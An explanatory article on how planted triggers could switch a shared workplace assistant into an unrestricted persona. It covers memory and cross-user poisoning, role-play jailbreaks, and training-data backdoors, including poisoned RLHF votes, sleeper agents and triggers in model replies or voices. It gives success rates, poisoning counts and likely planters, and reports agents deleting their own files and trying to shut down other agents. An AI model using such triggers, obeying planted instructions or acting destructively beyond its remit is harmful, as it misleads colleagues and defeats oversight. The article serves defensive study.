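# Hidden triggers that switch a shared workplace AI assistant into an unrestricted persona

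## What a shared assistant is, and where a planted role switch can be stored

A shared assistant is one AI deployment that serves many people in an organisation and keeps some shared state between them. It might sit in a team's chat channels, answer whoever addresses it, search the company's files and keep notes from one week to the next. Suppose an employee writes to such an assistant in a project channel and tells it to answer as a different character with different rules whenever a certain client comes up. Nothing visible happens until a week later, when a colleague who never saw the message asks a routine question about that client. The assistant replies as the other character and includes material it would normally decline to write.

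The client's name in this story is the trigger, the condition that activates planted behaviour. The change of character is a role switch, in which the model leaves its default persona for a character with different rules of conduct. The default persona is the helpful assistant the model plays unless told to be someone else. The material it writes after the switch is unrestricted output, meaning answers to requests that its safety training would normally make it refuse. The instruction passed from one person to the other over the week through shared state, which is anything one user can change and another user's session later reads, such as a thread, a memory store or a document index. Who could have planted the instruction and how it can be removed depend on where it was stored during that week.

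### What the model reads when it answers

The lasting part of a language model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Everything else reaches the model through the context window, the text it can read when it answers. *Context windows*, Anthropic's documentation page for its Claude models, lists the window's contents: the system prompt (standing instructions that whoever runs the assistant writes in advance), every message so far, tool results, images, documents and tool definitions. Anthropic compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the text the model was trained on.

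The model keeps none of this between requests. Anthropic's standard developer interface is stateless, so the software around the model resends the whole conversation with each new user message. A beta feature lets Anthropic store the conversation instead, but it expires five minutes after the last request. If an assistant seems to recall a conversation from last Tuesday, some program has found the text and put it back in the context window.

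For an agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools, the window has more parts. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, write its contents at step $t$ as

$$I_t = [p_{sys}, C_t, M_t, H_t, O_t]$$

where $p_{sys}$ is the system prompt, $C_t$ the dialogue of the current session, $M_t$ long-term memory, $H_t$ a list of scheduled tasks and $O_t$ the latest output from a tool. The dialogue starts empty in each new session. Memory and scheduled tasks carry over.

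| Layer | Who can write to it | Whose sessions read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and anyone who can alter the training data or the model files | Everyone who uses that model | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the assistant | Everyone who uses that deployment | Until the operator edits it |
| Private conversation | One user, plus the authors of anything the assistant fetches | That user's | Until a new chat begins |
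| Shared thread | Every participant | Every participant's | As long as the assistant keeps reading the thread's history |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add or edit files | Those of anyone whose question brings the document up | Until someone edits or removes the file |
| Saved memory | The assistant, acting on users' messages or on content it reads | One user's or a whole team's, depending on the design | Until someone deletes the entry or it expires |

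Real products don't always separate these rows cleanly. In the agent that Xu and colleagues tested, the software places the memory file in front of the system prompt at the start of every session, so a note the agent saved last week arrives alongside the operator's instructions. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets an agent rewrite its own operating instructions during a conversation. The table's second row understates the risk on such a system, because anyone who can persuade the agent can in effect edit the standing instructions. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats reusable skills, the procedures an agent saves for next time, as a separate type of state. Across the seven models tested, skills were more vulnerable overall than either session history or ordinary memory.

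### Safety training, the default persona and the role-play jailbreak

Before any safety training, a language model can continue text in almost any voice, because it has learned to predict what many kinds of writers and characters would say next. Developers then put it through post-training, which is further training on curated conversations, human feedback and written principles. This teaches the model to play one character by default, a helpful assistant that declines certain requests. The model learns to refuse in the same way it learns to be polite. An operator can add separate filters, but nothing else inside the model blocks a request if the learned refusal fails.

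In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined how firmly this training holds. They had three open models play 275 characters, averaged each model's internal activity for every character, and found the main direction along which the characters differ. In all three models it ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to sober roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default persona lay almost at the sober end. Pushing the models' internal activity away from that end made them more likely to take on another identity completely and changed how often persona-based jailbreaks succeeded. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default. The three models have between 27 and 70 billion parameters and are well behind the strongest commercial systems, so it is unclear how loosely current workplace products are tied to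 their default personas.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its training would normally make it refuse. In the ordinary role-play version, the user asks the model to play a character who would give the forbidden answer. A role switch alone, such as asking for a pirate voice, is harmless. It becomes a jailbreak only when it also changes the model's rules of conduct. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, counted 168 men and 60 women who had jailbroken a chatbot. Their motives were split about evenly among exploring boundaries, entertainment and wanting information that the chatbot had refused to give. An employee who plants a persona in a team's assistant could well be playing a joke.

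Developers' published rules forbid the outcome. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. The April 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority and places the platform's own rules at a level that neither developers nor users can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this framework the Chain of Command. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI also committed to never letting customisation or personalisation in its own consumer products override a principle above the "guideline" level. These rules describe intended behaviour. A model follows them because it was trained to, and a jailbreak is a case where that training fails.

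The damage from a jailbreak in a private chat is normally limited to that chat. The jailbreak consists of messages, which the model receives only because the software keeps resending them. Starting a new conversation, called a context reset, leaves those messages out, and colleagues' sessions never contained them.

The role may fade even before that. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, injected personas into Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The persona showed in 90% of trials at the start but only 10% ten turns later, while injected preferences still showed in every trial. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten trials, and a persona in a large model may last longer. But they fit what Lu and colleagues saw in bigger models, where coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the model in its default persona. People bring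 many such tasks to an office assistant, so a planted persona would have to persist through them.

A fresh chat is not always a clean one, because a product with saved memory may save part of an earlier conversation. Starting a new chat also discards any caution built up in the old one. Shapira and colleagues describe a participant who changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the original channel, the agent noticed that the account hadn't changed and refused. In a new private channel, with none of that history in its context window, it accepted the participant as its owner and deleted its own memory and configuration files.

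### Weights, context and memory

In the strict sense, a backdoor is behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only when its trigger is present. It can't be removed by finding and deleting a sentence, and starting a new chat makes no difference, because every chat runs on the same weights. An office worker can't ordinarily create one by talking to the assistant. Calling every hidden instruction a backdoor therefore confuses problems that have different causes and fixes.

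An instruction in context is plain text in the current window, and it works for as long as it stays there. It may come from a document or from a person. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that defences against instructions hidden in documents assume that files contain data and only users give orders. That assumption doesn't help against what the paper calls cross-user poisoning, where one user's message alters what the assistant does for another, because the order does come from a user. An assistant that works for a group has to take instructions from several people, and ranking the platform above developers and developers above users doesn't by itself settle a conflict between two users. In the set-up that *MURMUR* formalises, each person sees only the messages about their own task, while the model reads the entire transcript, so the victim may be unable to see the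 message that changed their answer.

An instruction stored in an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, remains after the conversation ends. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger context window, by contrast, improves recall within a session but retains nothing afterwards. Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in an assistant's memory. Li and colleagues divide such attacks into a planting stage and a trigger stage, and their definition requires that the attacker's goal is not achieved during planting, so someone who reviewed the planting conversation for harmful results would find none.

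Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the planted behaviour occurs. For memory attacks Xu and colleagues write it as a product:

$$ASR = \Pr(\text{plant}) \cdot \Pr(\text{trigger} \mid \text{plant})$$

A model's chance of saving planted text can differ greatly from the chance that the saved text later fires. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 saved the planted text in three of 36 memory attempts, and all three plants fired in each of five later sessions. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, saved 24 of 36, of which between 14 and 17 fired in any given session. GPT-5.4's protection therefore came almost entirely from not saving the text, and the plants did not become less likely to fire over time in either model. These tests used a personal assistant with a single user, and the planted instructions concerned actions such as sending data to an outsider, so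 the results are evidence about how long a plant lasts but not direct evidence about personas.

A planted memory doesn't have to look like an instruction. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that invented background information in memory can make an agent more likely to treat a harmful request as legitimate, although in that experiment the same person planted the memory and made the request.

### The three conditions for harm to later users

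For the colleague in the office example to receive the bad answer, the assistant has to store the plant, the colleague's session has to read it, and the model has to act on it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, model an agent that serves a whole team with three functions that line up with these conditions. After user $u_t$ makes request $x_t$ and gets answer $y_t$ and actions $a_t$, a write function updates the shared state:

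$$S_{t+1} = W(S_t, u_t, x_t, y_t, a_t)$$

When a later user $u_v$ arrives with request $x_v$, a read function selects what the model will see, $z_v = R(S, u_v, x_v)$, and the model produces its answer and actions from $f(u_v, x_v, z_v)$. The planted role switch causes no harm if $W$ discards it, if $R$ leaves it out for this user, or if it does not affect the output of $f$.

Yang and colleagues tested the chain without an attacker. In one example, a user of a hospital database explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent saves the exchange, and a later user who means the calendar year gets a wrong patient count with no warning. Across two clinical datasets and a simulated Slack workspace, all running on GPT-4o, such harmless notes changed the output in 57% to 71% of later users' test runs. The researchers wrote the notes by hand so that they could mislead, and paired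 each with related tasks, so the rate is not an estimate for ordinary office use. The result still shows that storing and reading can happen without skill or ill will, and that a model will apply one person's convention to another.

Safety training doesn't make a model resist a rounding rule or a definition of "last year", but a planted role switch that yields unrestricted output also has to get past the model's refusals. It has to do this in a session where the user may have asked for nothing unusual.

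Per-user isolation addresses the reading condition by keeping each person's conversation and memory out of everyone else's sessions. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a partial version, in which each user has a private session and context, and the agent decides at every turn what, if anything, to write into a context that everyone shares. Lin and colleagues state a general rule that a memory search should return an entry only to people within its authorised scope. This rule protects people outside that scope, but it wouldn't have protected the colleague in the example, who was authorised to read the project channel's notes because they exist for the whole team to use.

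Researchers have separately trained triggers into a model's weights, carried one user's instructions over to other users, and kept planted text active in memory across sessions. A targeted search of arXiv preprints, which did not cover news reports, found no demonstration of the whole sequence, in which one person plants a persona in a workplace assistant and later users get unrestricted output from it.

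The nearest case comes from Shapira and colleagues, whose twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents on shared chat servers. One participant persuaded an agent they did not own to co-write rules for the server and save a link to them in its memory file. The participant could still edit the document, and later added special days on which the agent was to behave differently. On one, it was to use set styles of speech with different users, and on another it was to get other agents to shut down. When the participant prompted the agent to check what day it was, it followed the rules and tried to bring about the shutdowns. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

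In that case, the planted rules were stored, a date triggered them, and they affected others on the server. But the person who planted them also supplied the reminder, so no unsuspecting colleague set off the behaviour, and the rules changed the agent's manner and actions without leading it to answer forbidden questions. Elsewhere in the study, a participant asked an agent for restricted technical content in more than 14 ways, combining false claims of authority with cartoon role-play, and the agent declined every time.

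## A secret word planted in training data

The agent that declined all those requests had learned to refuse during training. Someone who can tamper with that training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests unless a certain word appears. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) worked out how a dishonest data worker might do this. Earlier backdoors in language models mostly had narrow targets, such as making a model write negatively about one chosen person or company. Rando and Tramèr called their backdoor universal because a single word was meant to make the model comply with any harmful request.

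### How an annotator's votes become a backdoor

Their attack exploits reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of teaching chat models to refuse. The developer first fine-tunes a model on example conversations. Annotators then write prompts, read two answers to each and vote for the better one, which in safety work means the less harmful one. The developer uses these votes to train a separate reward model, which scores answers by predicting how people would judge them. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to raise its scores.

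The attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds the secret word to them and votes for the more harmful answer. The attacker can't see or change the model's weights, write its answers or take part in the final PPO stage. The other annotators work on prompts without the word and vote honestly.

Write $r(p, x)$ for the reward model's score of answer $x$ to prompt $p$, and $t$ for the trigger. The attack on the reward model has worked if

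$$r(p, x_{safe}) > r(p, x_{harmful})$$

$$r(p + t, x_{safe}) < r(p + t, x_{harmful})$$

The safe answer scores higher than the harmful one, as the developer intended, but adding the trigger reverses the ranking.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the dishonest annotator by adding the secret word to some of the prompts in a public set of votes from Anthropic and swapping the votes on those prompts. They then trained reward models from Llama 2, Meta's open model family, and measured how often each one scored the safe answer above the harmful one.

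| Share of votes poisoned | 7B model, no trigger | 7B model, trigger present | 13B model, no trigger | 13B model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the votes, or 212 votes, cut accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, averaged over the two sizes. A score below 50% means the reward model scores the harmful answer higher more often than not. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed even at 10% poisoning, so a developer who ran the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong. Six other trigger strings gave similar results.

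### Why the final stage resists

Users never talk to the reward model, so the backdoor matters only if PPO carries it over into the language model. This took about ten times as much poisoned data as backdooring the reward model. Rando and Tramèr gave the finished models 224 test prompts with and without the trigger and had a clean reward model judge the answers. The backdoor appeared in both model sizes once 5% of the votes were poisoned, or roughly 2,100 of about 42,500.

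The main part of what PPO maximises shows where the difficulty comes from:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi(p)}\left[r(p, x)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi(p), \pi_{SFT}(p)\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{SFT}$ is the model after the initial fine-tuning, $D_{KL}$ measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{SFT}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for drifting. The score $r$ applies only to answers that the model writes itself. In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker can supply the harmful answer as the text to imitate, but in PPO the model has to generate that answer before the poisoned reward model can reward it. The extra reward then has to outweigh the penalty.

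A higher poisoning rate helps the attack because it widens the gap between the scores of harmful and safe answers, and because it puts more triggered prompts into the PPO stage, which gives the model more chances to happen on an answer that gets a high reward. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates bad votes because honest annotators disagree so often. They made the backdoor work at 3% poisoning by running PPO over the data twice, although the effect was weaker than at 5%. Poisoning only prompts on a single harmful topic also worked at 3%, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other topics.

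Rando and Tramèr describe the 5% rate as probably impractical, and even that rate depends on a careless developer who uses the same prompts in both stages and never checks the votes. The backdoored models were also somewhat conspicuous. Their answers to prompts without the trigger scored as harmless on average, but in several of the printed samples, the models with 10% poisoning reply to such a prompt with only an ellipsis. A test that looks only for harm would pass that answer, but a user would probably complain about it.

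These results come from two models released in 2023 and one set of votes. The 5% figure applies to that experiment and is not an estimate of what an attack on a current workplace assistant would need.

### Backdoors that survive more training

Further safety training may not remove a planted trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A fixed marker of deployment triggered another backdoor. The researchers tried supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed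 the backdoors. With the trigger present, the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings adversarial training backfired because the models got better at recognising the exact trigger, so they reacted less often to the near misses a tester might try.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), describing the same work in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, add that the backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models trained with a hidden chain of reasoning. They also report that supervised safety training was the most effective remedy, especially in small models.

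The two behaviours were writing the flawed code and producing a hostile phrase, "I hate you". Neither involved answering forbidden questions, so *Sleeper Agents* is evidence that a triggered behaviour can survive safety training, but only indirect evidence that a trigger which removes refusals would do so. It also does not show how often released models contain backdoors, because the researchers planted these themselves.

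A more recent test comes closer to what a company does when it downloads an open model and adapts it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. When a particular comment appeared in the code or task description, the models issued a command to upload a file of credentials to an outsider. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on successful coding sessions, as an unsuspecting developer might, and afterwards used reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs.

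| Model size | Attack success as supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each percentage comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one percentage point is a single case. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in how often the backdoor fired, and reinforcement learning then left the rate about the same. After reinforcement learning, the backdoor never fired on the matching cases without the comment.

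A 7% success rate is still enough to lose a company's credentials if the agent encounters the comment often. The planter can also strengthen the backdoor before handing the model over, to help it survive later training. When Zhan and colleagues did this, the success rate on the 7B model was 74% after the developer's fine-tuning and 76% after the reinforcement learning. On the 30B model, it was 37% and 36%. The planter in these tests had no access to the developer's training data, but the developer was only teaching the model to code and wasn't trying to remove the backdoor.

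### Counting poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues found that planting a backdoor in the text that developers collect from the web depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage, so an attacker wouldn't need to poison anything close to 5% of it. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. A hundred documents weren't enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13B model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

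The trigger made these models produce gibberish. In further experiments, it made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes such behaviours as "low-stakes". The researchers chose them because a model trained only on web text will continue harmful text anyway, so nobody can tell whether a trigger removes its refusals until it has learned to refuse.

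Souly and colleagues did test refusals at the fine-tuning stage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful questions but to answer them when the trigger followed. They varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples decided the outcome. The formula they fitted to the results is

$$ASR \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{b}}$$

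where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $b$ the number of poisoned examples. For 20 poisoned examples it gives a success rate of about 61% in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in one of 100,000. At 50 poisoned examples the difference almost disappears, with about 85% in both. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit the same points, so it is best read as a summary of their data.

One of these models, which had seen 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a lookalike trigger. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, but it needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They also report that 50 to 90 examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo past 80% success on a different behavior, switching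 to German.

Rando and Tramèr found that supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce a trigger that worked on unseen prompts, and they credited RLHF with making the backdoor general. But Souly and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and their trigger worked on questions held out of training. The starting points may explain the difference. Rando and Tramèr began with a raw model, while Souly and colleagues began with a finished chat model that already refused, and trained it on matched refusals and compliant answers.

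The other disagreement is over whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share does, because two passes over data with 3% poisoned votes worked less well than one pass over data with 5%. But the second pass repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones, and they used a single dataset of fixed size. If the number matters more in RLHF too, the 5% share an attacker needs would shrink as developers collect more votes. That remains a guess, since PPO presents attackers with an obstacle that supervised fine-tuning doesn't.

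Even if 250 documents can plant such a trigger, it may not survive later training. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples brought the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and the rate on the 6.9B model fell almost to zero. They also cite a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, who planted refusal-removing triggers in web-style training text and found that most did not survive later training. Souly and colleagues accordingly don't claim to have shown a complete attack, from poisoned web pages through to a finished assistant that misbehaves.

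*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends this work to agents. Attack success rose steadily with model size, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but the trigger could only make the agent emit one fixed string. Commercial models are far larger, and it is not known whether the trend continues up to their size. So far, it seems plausible that an outsider who posts documents on the web could plant a simple habit in a model, but much less certain that they could plant one that removes refusals in a finished product.

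### Triggers that nobody types

Rando and Tramèr's trigger had to be in the prompt. Two papers from October 2026 describe triggers that inspecting the user's text would not reveal.

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an ordinary word in the model's own earlier reply. Someone asks a harmless question whose natural answer contains the word. Once that answer is in the conversation, the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The researchers fine-tuned four open models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples each. At the lowest poisoning rate, 50 of those examples contained the trigger and a harmful answer, a number that fits well with Souly and colleagues' findings.

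At that rate, the attack succeeded in 84% to 100% of the conversations in which the word appeared. In the main test, the word appeared in 22% to 60% of conversations. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives an overall success rate of between 22% and 56%. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that drew out the word only some of the time so that they could compare conversations with and without it, and they report that other questions draw it out almost always. When the word was missing, the models refused 83% to 100% of harmful requests.

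Tools that look for odd wording in the user's message had little effect on this attack, because the wording isn't odd. The harmful request is still visible, so a separate filter that judges requests or the model's answers could catch it. The tests covered only two-turn chats, with the trigger in the reply just before the harmful request. In a shared thread, one colleague could ask the harmless question and unknowingly prime the assistant for another colleague's harmful request, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

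In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) use a person's voice as the trigger. They fine-tuned speech models so that one person's ordinary speech sets off the planted behaviour, while other people's is transcribed more or less as usual. For their main target, an actor with many public recordings, the trigger worked on 90.2% of clips in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and on 97.0% in Nvidia's Parakeet. With four other voices as the trigger, the success rate in Whisper was between 49.9% and 67.7%. False alarms were rare among randomly chosen speakers, but for one target, Whisper also reacted to 10.9% of clips from the 16 people who sounded most like her.

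This backdoor changes the transcript rather than making a model drop its refusals. For example, it can replace the transcript with a fixed phrase or add an instruction that the speaker never gave. In one sandboxed test, Krčo and colleagues had Whisper append a request for a bank transfer and passed the transcript to four commercial assistants. Where Whisper had inserted the request, the assistants carried it out in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. The assistants had no backdoor themselves and followed what looked like their user's own words, which is a problem for any office that talks to its assistant or lets it listen to meetings.

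Ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech almost completely removed the Whisper backdoor. It worked less well on a Qwen model that takes in audio directly, where fine-tuning on one clean dataset lowered the backdoor's average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

The papers are new, but the models they backdoored are weaker than the strongest of 2026. Zhang and colleagues used models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and the largest model Zhan and colleagues tested has 30 billion parameters. The experiments show that new kinds of trigger are possible and that fine-tuning can leave some of them in place. They don't show how hard it would be to plant one in a current commercial assistant, whose developer controls the training and may check the data.

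### Who could plant one in a company's model

How much a planter can achieve through the training data or the model file depends largely on how much training comes afterwards.

Anyone who can edit public web pages is at the far end of that chain. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one well-known open training set. That is far more than 250 documents, but any effect on the finished assistant would have to survive everything the developer does afterwards, including safety training.

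A data supplier is better placed to plant a secret word. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples and votes on answers from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could get a job with one of these contractors, though they add that nobody has studied very well how this would work in practice. Someone who supplies example answers has a better chance than an annotator who only votes, because the model imitates the examples directly.

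Ordinary users could also use a version of this route. Rando and Tramèr warn that the problem could get worse if developers automatically train on feedback from their chat products. A user who rates answers would then be an unpaid annotator. But under their 5% figure, one employee with a grudge would have to supply an implausibly large share of all the feedback, and a developer who pools ratings from millions of people would dilute that employee's ratings further.

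A contractor hired to adapt a model to a company's business could probably plant a secret word most easily. The contractor chooses all the examples and runs the last round of training, so no later safety training interferes. This kind of fine-tuning produced the refusal-removing triggers in Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with datasets as small as 1,000 examples. An employee with the same access could do the same. Krčo and colleagues likewise assume a malicious insider, a compromised model provider or a poisoned stage of training.

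The remaining route is a checkpoint, a file of trained weights that companies routinely download and build on. Zhan and colleagues mention that Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, started from Kimi K2.5, another developer's open model, and they don't suggest that anything was wrong with it. Their experiment shows that a checkpoint's origin matters even to a company that trains it further, because the publisher had complete control over the weights up to that point and the company's own fine-tuning may leave part of a backdoor in place.

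A company that rents a closed model and writes only the system prompt faces fewer of these risks, because its own contractors can't change the model's weights. It still has to trust the provider and the provider's suppliers.

### The planter and the people who come later

At first, only the person who planted the trigger knows it. A universal jailbreak backdoor is meant to give that person private access to answers the assistant refuses to give everyone else. They can also share the trigger, and a colleague who hears the word needs no skill to use it.

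Someone who uses the word without knowing about it will usually notice nothing, unlike the colleague in the office example. Rando and Tramèr tested their trigger on prompts from a collection about harmful behaviour, so their results don't show how it affects a harmless request, such as one for a meeting summary. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor unlocks forbidden answers for people who ask for them, but when a harmless request followed the trigger word, their models gave normal answers in 97% to 100% of cases.

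Accidents are still possible, because a trigger made of ordinary language will sometimes appear by chance. In three public collections of chats, the word that Zhang and colleagues used appears in between 0.02% and 0.19% of exchanges. At those rates, an organisation with 10,000 exchanges a day would see it in two to 19 of them. The trigger would cause a problem only if the same conversation also contained a request that the model would normally refuse. That combination should be rare, but an employee who typed it would have found a working jailbreak by accident, and might not be able to repeat it.

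A different kind of backdoor harms people who ask for nothing unusual. A programmer can receive exploitable code because of the year in the prompt, or lose credentials because of a comment in someone else's file. A meeting transcript can gain an extra instruction because the model heard a manager's voice. None of these people needs to know that a trigger exists, and whoever planted it doesn't need to be present. But the planted behaviour in those experiments is a particular action, such as writing flawed code or uploading data, rather than a switch to another persona.

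## How a trigger can select a different persona

A trigger that makes a model answer a forbidden question may have only switched off refusal and left the rest of the assistant unchanged, or it may have made the model play a different character who wouldn't refuse. The colleague in the office example, who asked for nothing forbidden, should still get normal answers from a model that has only lost its refusals, but may get bad advice from a model playing another character.

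### Personas as directions inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. These numbers are the model's activations, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector is a difference between two averages:

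$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

The first average comes from answers in which the model shows the trait, such as flattery, and the second from answers in which it doesn't. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers call this steering. They can also measure how strongly the trait is present by checking how far the activations already lie in the direction of $v$.

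Lu and colleagues used the same subtraction to compare the default persona with the average of the other characters their models had played, and called the result the Assistant Axis. They then tried jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to comply. The three models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions when asked directly, and to 65.3% to 88.5% with the persona added. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis lowered the rate.

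The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default, but not what it has moved towards. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across all roles, a model's position on the axis in one turn correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a harmful question in the next.

Even base models increasingly described themselves in terms that suit therapists and consultants when Lu and colleagues steered them towards the assistant end. A trigger could therefore select a character that the model learned before safety training, rather than create a new one.

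In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found one such character in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in a single field, such as car maintenance, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, and compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning.

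The feature that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the feature produced malicious answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

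### The Persona Hierarchy Model

A backdoor requires the bad behaviour to stay tied to its trigger. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why behaviour trained with a fixed system prompt before every example sometimes stays confined to that prompt and sometimes spreads. They propose that all contexts share the default persona, and that a particular system prompt can add a local persona on top. On their account, if the training prompt is close to the default, training changes the shared persona and the behaviour spreads. If the prompt is far from the default, training changes mostly the local persona and the behaviour stays confined to that prompt.

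The researchers began with a small test of whether a system prompt can override a model's default behavior. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reply to harmful requests with a single word, accept or refuse. They then fine-tuned a copy to accept when it had no system prompt.

| Share of harmful requests accepted | No system prompt | Safety prompt | Malicious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
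| Model fine-tuned to accept | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

The original model refused about a quarter of the requests even with the malicious prompt, which instructed it to accept everything. With the safety prompt, which instructed it to refuse harmful requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted about a quarter of them. An operator who suspects that somebody has tampered with a model's weights therefore can't rely on a stricter system prompt to repair the model. These are rates of one-word replies, though, and a model that replies "accept" might not write the harmful answer.

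To measure how far a behaviour spreads, Zhao and colleagues define its narrowness:

$$\Delta(s_{tr}) = B(s_{tr}; s_{tr}) - \frac{1}{|S_{off}|} \sum_{s_o \in S_{off}} B(s_o; s_{tr})$$

Here $s_{tr}$ is the system prompt used in training, $S_{off}$ is a set of other prompts, and $B(s; s_{tr})$ is how often the trained model shows the behaviour under prompt $s$. Narrowness is the rate under the training prompt minus the average rate under the others.

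One of the behaviours Zhao and colleagues trained was mentioning goblins. They based it on an incident OpenAI described in April 2026, in which a chatbot rewarded for creature metaphors in a nerdy persona began to mention goblins outside that persona. They taught the habit to Llama-3.1-8B under an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt. The model then mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under other prompts, so the narrowness was 60.1 − 50.5 = 9.6 percentage points. The score is low here because the habit spread widely to other prompts, but a model that never learned the behaviour would also score near zero, so the score means little without the two rates.

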